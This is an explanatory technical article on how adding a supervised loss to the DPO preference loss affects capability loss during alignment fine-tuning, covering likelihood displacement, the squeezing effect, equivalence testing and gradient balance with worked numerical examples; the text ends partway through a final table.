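# Combining supervised and preference losses to limit capability loss in alignment fine-tuning

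## What are the two training objectives, and what can alignment training cost?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, and a likely continuation of a question can be a second question, a common misconception or an insult. Alignment fine-tuning trains the model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased answers. It draws on two objectives. The first trains the model to reproduce good answers, and the second trains it to favour a better answer over a worse one. Both can weaken abilities the model already had, and developers often add the first objective to the second in the hope of limiting that damage.

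*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that much later work follows, which turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. The labelers then ranked competing answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

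### The supervised loss

A loss is a number that training pushes down. The supervised loss (SFT loss, for supervised fine-tuning) measures how improbable the model finds a target answer. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The supervised loss takes the negative logarithm of each of these probabilities and averages them:

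$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a target answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current weights $\theta$. The logarithms are natural, so their values are in nats.

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, and their average, the loss, is 0.768. Most of it comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.536. Raising the target's probability must lower the probability of something else, but the loss doesn't specify what, because the formula contains no wrong answer. Some papers call this loss the negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy loss.

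### Preference pairs and DPO

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. A preference pair records such a judgement: a prompt with two answers, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). To learn from pairs, researchers need an assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

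$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbols $y_w$ and $y_l$ stand for the chosen and rejected answers (the subscripts mean winner and loser). When their rewards are equal, the probability of preferring $y_w$ is one half. It rises to 0.73 when the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, and to 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

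In the InstructGPT recipe, reinforcement learning maximises the rewards given by the separate reward model. Standard practice subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A setting called beta ($\beta$) controls the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that both the reward model and the reinforcement learning are unnecessary. Its method, DPO, has since become the most widely used preference loss of its kind.

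The derivation is short. For any reward, the problem of maximising reward minus penalty has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

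$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, what remains of an answer's reward is beta times $d(y)$, the rise in the answer's log-probability over its value under the reference model:

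$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A computer can evaluate this directly. Beta times the difference between the two answers of a pair is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows:

$$m = \beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs. The margin is beta times how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

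At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so $d$ is 0 for both answers and the margin is 0 for every pair. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, every DPO run that starts this way has an initial loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Both would be the same if the chosen answer had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6. The loss can therefore decrease while the chosen answer becomes less likely, which is one source of the trouble with preference training.

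Beta also determines how large a gap a given margin represents. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 nats between $d(y_w)$ and $d(y_l)$ at a beta of 0.1, but only 2 nats at 0.5. The loss flattens as the margin grows, so with a large beta it becomes small while the model is still close to the reference, which is why beta represents the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Margins from different papers are often not comparable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), for instance, divides each log-probability by the length of the answer before taking the difference. With a beta of 0.5, its margin of about 7 means a gap of 14 nats per token, a far larger shift than a margin of 7 over a whole answer.

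### Capability loss and the alignment tax

Capability loss is a drop in accuracy on tasks that developers did not intend alignment training to affect. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax when alignment training causes it, or a safety tax if the training was for safety.

The term "alignment tax" was first used more broadly, for the whole extra cost of building an aligned system. markovial and Dakara include developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The EA Forum entry on the term cites an April 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Askell and colleagues (2021) applied the term to experiments on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that a prompt written to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models somewhat less accurate on code, but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters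 more accurate.

Askell's group measured the effect of prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to preference training. After reinforcement learning, their model did worse than the original GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and labelers liked the model's answers just as much. Text reused in this way, to keep a model from forgetting what it learned in an earlier training stage, is called replay data. Later work adds a closely related remedy to DPO.

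*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score on a general evaluation before alignment training minus the score after it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning ability and adds that there is no tax if the score holds or rises. The result depends on which model is used as the "before" model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the pretrained model, whereas *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. If a model scores 60 after pretraining, 68 after supervised fine-tuning and 65 after DPO, there is no tax relative to the pretrained model but a tax of 3 points relative to the fine-tuned one. The second comparison is fairer for judging a preference loss because it isolates the effect of that training step.

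Alignment training is meant to lower some scores. A model that used to explain how to make a nerve agent and now refuses has become less compliant, as its developers intended. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts a drop in helpfulness against the training only on benign requests, where a helpful answer is both safe and expected. Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process therefore counts, while refusing to explain how to kill a neighbour does not. The study also compares each aligned answer with one from a baseline, so that it doesn't blame alignment training for existing weaknesses.

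The alignment tax is also not inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that trade-offs between safety and usefulness appear under particular training and evaluation protocols. It recommends measuring both together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Measuring a loss

Comparing two averages is not enough to measure usefulness, because one benchmark score can rise while a related ability declines. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a series of DPO runs on the model Mistral-7B at different values of beta. Accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K peaked at a beta of 0.02, so anyone choosing beta by that test would have picked a model that did badly on a set of direct probes of logical reasoning.

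Losses can also go unnoticed in a single benchmark's score, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions with the supervised loss alone and then tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the test items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the reported accuracy would have risen by only 0.05 percentage points. Whether this matters depends on what the items test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that it matters for knowledge, since remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the two kinds of change separately.

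Some changes in which questions a model answers correctly are due to chance. If two models guess at random on two-option questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on a quarter of them on average, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the amount that guessing would produce.

A finding of "no significant difference" can also mislead. A standard significance test assumes that nothing changed and looks for evidence against that assumption. If it finds none, the ability may have survived, or the test may have been too small to detect the loss. Singh (2026) points out in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that nothing is detectable with a small enough evaluation. For example, if a model scores 80% on 100 questions before training and 76% on another 100 of the same kind afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 7.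 The difference is not significant, but a serious loss is still possible.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the true change is at least as large as a chosen bound, say 2 points either way. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), runs one test to rule out a fall as large as the bound and another to rule out a rise as large. The researcher may call the ability preserved, within that bound, only if both tests succeed. At the customary 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly inside the bound. The researcher must set the bound before seeing the results, because afterwards it is always possible to choose one that the results satisfy.

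Yuan applied the procedure to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, after preference training on material about company filings. The study used a bound of 5 points and covered eight training runs, with 160 test items for each of three tasks.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
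| Writing a structured tool call | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Sorting a query under one of five labels | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The mean of the three changes, a fall of 11.4 points, is not representative of any of them. In the tool-call row, the average loss is within the bound, but one interval extends below −5, so Yuan could not certify the ability as preserved. Yuan chose the five-point bound by judgement, and a developer who cannot accept a 3-point loss would need a tighter one.

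An effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied how the software wrapped around a model affects its safety scores, reports one set-up whose effect was both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within 2 points.

Singh estimates that certifying a change within 2 points takes about 1,184 test items for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Halving the bound quadruples the number of items. The estimates depend on how often two versions of a model typically disagree on single items, and Singh took those rates from compressed models, which are copies stored at lower numerical precision. Preference training may well change more answers than compression does, which would require even more items.

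### The combined loss

The remedy at issue adds the supervised loss to the preference loss with a weight, lambda:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

When lambda is 0, this is preference training alone. The supervised term often uses the chosen answer from the same pair as its target, but it can use other text. Combining the two losses is about as old an idea as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from the same period, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that added a weighted supervised loss to a ranking loss.

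Yuan's model was trained on such a sum, with a lambda of 0.5, and still lost 30 points on one task. Without a matching run at lambda 0, we can't tell whether the supervised term prevented a larger drop, had no effect, or contributed to the drop. Only comparisons with and without the term can show how much ability it preserves and how much it weakens the change in behaviour that the preference training was meant to produce.

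## Why can preference training alone damage a model?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Any change that widens this gap in favor of the preferred answer lowers the loss, even if it makes both answers less likely and shifts their probability to a third answer that nobody has judged. Training also adjusts weights that the model uses for every other task, and the loss has no term for those tasks.

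### What the loss leaves open

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with no prompt and only three possible answers. The true rewards of answers a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the preference data consist of a single comparison, in which a beat b. Because the reference model gives a and b the same probability, its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

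$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of 0 whenever $\pi(b)$ is 0 and $\pi(a)$ is not, regardless of how the probability is split between a and c.

| Model | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Everything on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
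| Half on c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nearly everything on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The model that puts half its probability on c has a perfect loss, but its answers are worse on average than they were before training.

This doesn't contradict the derivation of DPO, which guarantees only that the model is the best one for some reward that fits the data. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is beta times the rise in its log-probability. With a beta of 0.1, the half-on-c model implies a reward for c that is 0.15 higher than the reward for a. That is wrong, but the data don't rule it out because their only comparison did not involve c. More comparisons of a and b would not help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that even with unlimited comparisons, DPO's solution is arbitrary for answers the data do not cover.

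Training starts at the reference model and takes many small steps, so which of these solutions it reaches depends on the direction of those steps.

### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest, and training moves them a little way in the opposite direction. For one preference pair with margin $m$, the DPO gradient is

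$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is a single positive number that sets the size of the step and is largest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

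Beta and the reference model appear only in that factor. Liu and colleagues conclude that beta changes the scale of each example's gradient but not its direction. If raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one also increases the probability of c, no value of beta will redirect that step. Over a batch of pairs, beta can still change the direction of the summed gradient, because it changes how much each pair counts.

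Beta does change how the push develops over time. At the start of training the margin is 0 and the factor is half of beta, so it is 0.05 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.25 for a beta of 0.5. Once the gap between the two answers has widened by 10 nats, the factor is 0.027 for the smaller beta and 0.003 for the larger one. A large beta therefore pushes harder at first and fades much sooner. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the same reversal. This reversal helps to explain why some papers treat a large beta as strong pressure from the preferences, while in the derivation of DPO it means a strong pull towards the reference model.

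The factor that scales each step never becomes negative, so a pair never moves the model back towards the reference. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen 10 nats below its reference value and that of the rejected answer 30 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the next step is about a quarter the size of the first, but it has the same form and still lowers the rejected answer. Only an opposite preference, on the same pair or a related one, would push the other way.

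Reinforcement learning handles the reference model differently. Its penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over answers that the model in training writes itself:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the model begins to write c, c turns up in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO computes the same difference of logarithms, but only for the two answers in each pair. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that when the data cover only part of the possible answers, a model trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. In the three-answer example, if the reference probability of c were one in ten billion, a model that put half its probability on c would have a divergence of about 11 nats. That figure grows without limit as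 the reference probability shrinks, while the DPO loss stays at 0. Song's group then added a KL penalty, measured on fresh answers from the model, to the DPO loss. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote better summaries than one trained with plain DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

The preference loss has no term for prompts missing from the preference data. If every pair concerns rude replies, the loss doesn't measure how well the model does algebra. But the two tasks share weights, so a step that makes a rude reply less likely also shifts the answers to algebra problems. Training corrects that shift only if it happens to narrow the gap between the preferred and rejected replies in some pair.

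### Likelihood displacement

During preference training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the preference loss falls. Several groups had already noticed this pattern when Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. Razin's group calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

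Researchers had previously attributed the chosen answer's loss of probability to long answers, large datasets or the model's limited capacity. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations in a much simpler setting. They asked a model to agree or disagree with statements in one token, trained it briefly with the supervised loss on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The chosen token still lost probability in every run. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

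The cause lies in the model's last layer, where the prompt and the text so far are condensed into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. A DPO gradient step on the hidden vector moves it in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This also changes the score of every other token, according to how well that token's vector lines up with the difference.

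Here is a made-up example of how preference training can go wrong. Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ only along a direction that runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The step from "Never" to "No" points towards agreement. Moving the hidden vector one unit that way adds 2 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 2 from "No" and subtracts 3 from "Never".

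| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.134 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.863 |

Preference training raised the probability of "No" relative to "Never" from 17 times as likely to 46 times as likely. This improved the loss, even though the model now outputs "Yes" instead of either answer.

The example also shows why similar pairs are the worst case. "No" and "Never" are only 1 apart, so moving the hidden vector by one unit widens the gap in log-probability by just 1 nat. If they were 4 apart, a quarter of that movement would have the same effect. The more similar two answers are, the further the hidden vector has to move to reach a given margin, and the more the scores of other tokens change.

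Longer answers have a hidden vector at every position. For such answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the hidden vectors of each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. The theory behind the score assumes that training can adjust hidden vectors freely, a considerable simplification, so the test on real models matters more. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes. The similarity that matters is inside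 the model, and a reader comparing the two texts may not notice it. The same group also found catastrophic displacement in safety training, where many pairs consisted of two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland asked where the probability goes when almost every answer they track is losing it. They begin with the downward push on the rejected answer alone, at a single position in the text. A step of size $\eta$ changes the scores $z$ as follows, where $p$ stands for the current probabilities:

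$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \;\text{ for every other token } j$$

Each of the other tokens gets a boost proportional to its current probability. The most likely of them gains the most, and because probabilities must add up to one, a token with a small boost can end up less likely than before. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1, far larger than any real step, from two starting points.

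| Token | Rejected token unlikely: before | after | Rejected token likely: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely alternative | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.350 | 0.516 |
| Chosen | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| Another alternative | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.315 |

When the rejected token is likely, lowering its probability frees a good deal for the other tokens, and all three alternatives gain. An unlikely rejected token has very little probability to lose. It drops by 0.008, while the most likely alternative gains 0.103, nearly all of it from the chosen token and the other alternative. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answer, which is common when the answers come from people or other models. Answers written by the model being trained, called on-policy data,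 are more likely under that model and so cause less squeezing.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. At the first position where the two answers differ, this cancels the side effects on other tokens exactly, so only the scores of the two competing tokens receive a direct push. After that position the preceding text is different in each answer, so DPO pushes down each later token of the rejected answer without an offsetting upward push in the same context. The shared weights carry the effect over to similar text.

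To check this in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked how likely many kinds of answer were during training. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position became more likely. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the chosen answers rose in supervised training. Such a sequence is not necessarily good text. Making it more likely reinforces whatever the model was already likely to write, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

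Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern in Pythia-410M. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 nats for chosen answers, 26.35 for rejected answers and 27.55 for unrelated answers, while it rose by 5.85 for the most likely output. They then weakened the downward push only where the rejected answer was already improbable. With this change, chosen answers rose by more than 1 nat and unrelated answers fell by less than 4, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers was smaller. This suggests that pushing down improbable answers causes much of the damage. But the change also kept the margin in the loss smaller, so the upward push on chosen answers faded more slowly, which may explain part of the improvement.

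Another test of the idea gave mixed results. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model with the supervised loss on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO began. The squeezing weakened, and after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred this model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time. When Mouiche and Bahi did the same with Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 12.20 nats during DPO, slightly more than without the extra supervised training.

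The squeezing argument describes a single step, but a training run has thousands. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against applying the argument to a whole run. They took the answers that a model gave at the end of DPO and measured, at checkpoints during training, whether the upward and downward halves of the gradient made those answers more likely. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the upward half accounted for most of the increase and the downward half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward half did make the final answers more likely, but only late in training. Squeezing is a real tendency of each downward push, but it is still uncertain how much of a finished model's behaviour it explains.

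The downward push also applies to the whole rejected answer, which may be grammatical, mostly correct and of a sensible length, and still lose on one point. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO suppresses these good features along with the bad ones, because the chosen answer's probability can't exceed 1, whereas its ratio to the rejected answer's probability keeps growing as the latter approaches 0. Their example is the token that ends an answer. If training suppresses it, answers get longer. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, DPO made answers about 70% longer than the supervised model's with a beta of 0.1, and about 50% longer with a beta of 0.3. The longer answers also won more comparisons, even after an adjustment for length.

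### Margins and reasoning ability

If the margin can grow while probability moves to bad answers, it should be a poor guide to what a model can still do. *The Viscosity of Logic* tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. It measured reasoning with two syllogisms and one question about ordering, and the score was how much more likely the model was to give the right answer than the wrong one. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score across the 13 runs was −0.91, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have tended to pick the one that reasoned worst.

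That correlation measures only how regularly the two quantities move together, not how far they move, and the paper describes LLaMA's logic scores as flat across the sweep. Three problems are also a very small sample. For Mistral-7B, the correlation with logic was +0.27, but larger margins went with worse scores on producing a required format (−0.70) and on handling negated questions (−0.64).

The runs also differ in beta, which scales the margin. If the reported margins include beta, the Mistral run with the smallest margin (1.4, at a beta of 0.0005) had a gap of about 2,800 nats between its answers, while the run with the largest margin (8.3, at a beta of 0.1) had a gap of 83. So a developer can't use the margin to choose between runs with different betas, and the sweep doesn't show that reasoning gets worse as the gap widens.

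The same study also suggests that losses can persist. Mistral models trained at a beta of 0.02 and then at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on logic over five repetitions, compared with +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01. The first group also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the difference.

### When a falling probability is harmless

None of these mechanisms makes a loss of ability inevitable. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and related methods have often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, and infer that displacement may often be benign in such settings. A long answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and a model can shift from one wording to a paraphrase without forgetting anything.

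A fall can even be desirable. Song and colleagues consider data in which both answers to a prompt are mediocre. A model that has learned from many pairs what people like may then move probability away from both and towards a better answer that is not in the data. The shift in the three-answer example would be an improvement if c were the best answer instead of the worst. The loss does not guarantee that a network will generalise in the right direction, which depends on what the network has learned.

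It also matters where in the answer the probability falls. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens moved by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a typical answer was about 10 nats. A 10-nat drop in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens barely change.

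## What does adding a supervised term change?

The supervised term makes the loss depend on how likely the chosen answer is, and not only on its lead over the rejected one. If the target is the chosen answer $y_w$, which has $T$ tokens, the combined loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat with this loss on school mathematics problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer (chosen) with ones that did not (rejected). The chosen solutions became less likely during training under DPO alone, but more likely with the supervised term. The gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected solutions grew in both cases.

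In the three-answer example, where a was preferred to b and neither was compared with c, the DPO loss is 0 for every model that sometimes answers a and never answers b. Liu and colleagues use the example to show that the supervised term distinguishes these models, because that term depends on the probability of a.

| Model | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | DPO loss | Supervised loss | Combined loss ($\lambda = 1$) |
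|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.799 | 1.492 |
| Nearly everything on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Half on c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Everything on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any positive lambda breaks the tie in favour of a, because a is the chosen answer in the data. The supervised term would pull the model towards a even if c were the best of the three, so it helps only as far as the chosen answers are worth imitating.

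The supervised loss alone would reach the same solution here, but on real text it can also make rejected answers more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained the small model OPT-350M on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. The rejected answers also became more likely, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Pang's group found the same rise in the likelihood of rejected solutions when it trained on correct solutions alone.

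The arithmetic at a single position in the text shows why. A supervised step of size $s$ changes the scores $z$ of the tokens as follows:

$$\Delta z_{\text{chosen}} = +s\,(1 - p_{\text{chosen}}), \qquad \Delta z_j = -s\,p_j \;\text{ for every other token } j$$

The supervised loss takes the most probability from the most likely alternative, which is the reverse of the squeezing effect. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.20, its most likely rival 0.70, another alternative 0.09 and the rejected token 0.01. One supervised step of size 1 raises the chosen token to 0.50 and lowers the rival to 0.39. The rejected token rises slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0112, because its score hardly changes while the rival's drops. Only the preference loss specifically penalises the rejected answer.

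### How the two gradients balance

For one pair, the gradient of the combined loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\Big(\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \frac{\lambda}{T}\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;+\; \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The supervised term adds $\lambda/T$ to the upward weight and does not change the downward weight, so the direction of the gradient step changes. For a single pair, adjusting $\beta$ cannot change that direction.

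Pang's group used a beta of 0.1 and a lambda of 1 on these problems. For a chosen answer of 200 tokens, the supervised weight stays at 1/200, or 0.005, throughout training. The preference weight starts ten times larger and shrinks as the margin grows.

| Margin | Gap between the answers (nats) | Preference weight | Supervised weight | Upward weight divided by downward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
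| 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.005 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0269 | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0119 | 0.005 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 8.47 |

The supervised term is a small correction at first, matters as much as the preference loss when the margin is just under 3, and dominates after that. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the DPO gradient, but the supervised term still pushes the model to imitate the chosen answer. That push also fades as the model becomes confident of each token, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ shrinks.

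The gap at which the preference and supervised weights are equal depends on beta and the length of the chosen answer. With a beta of 0.5, the preference weight starts at 50 times the supervised weight, but the two are equal once the gap reaches 9 nats, compared with 29 nats at a beta of 0.1. With a beta of 0.1 and a chosen answer of only 20 tokens, the two weights are equal at the first step.

The term does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step, the chosen answer loses probability if

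$$g_w \cdot g_l \;>\; \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda/T}{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}\Big)\,\lVert g_w \rVert^2$$

The factor in brackets is the ratio in the last column of the table. Under DPO alone it is 1. The inner product on the left is large when the model represents the two answers in similar ways, and the same similarity makes a pair score badly on CHES. If the inner product stays at 1.3 times $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, the combined loss at first lowers the chosen answer's probability, because the factor starts at only 1.1. That probability begins to recover when the gap between the two answers reaches about 16 nats.

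With very similar answers, the two losses can pull in opposite directions. In the earlier made-up example, the vectors for "Never", "No" and "Yes" lay on one line, and training to prefer "No" to "Never" moved the model towards "Yes". If the model can move only along that line, the combined loss with a beta of 0.1 is lowest at these probabilities:

| Lambda | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | "No" relative to "Never" |
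|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 17.0 |
| 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 1 | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.044 | 0.136 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 12.5 |

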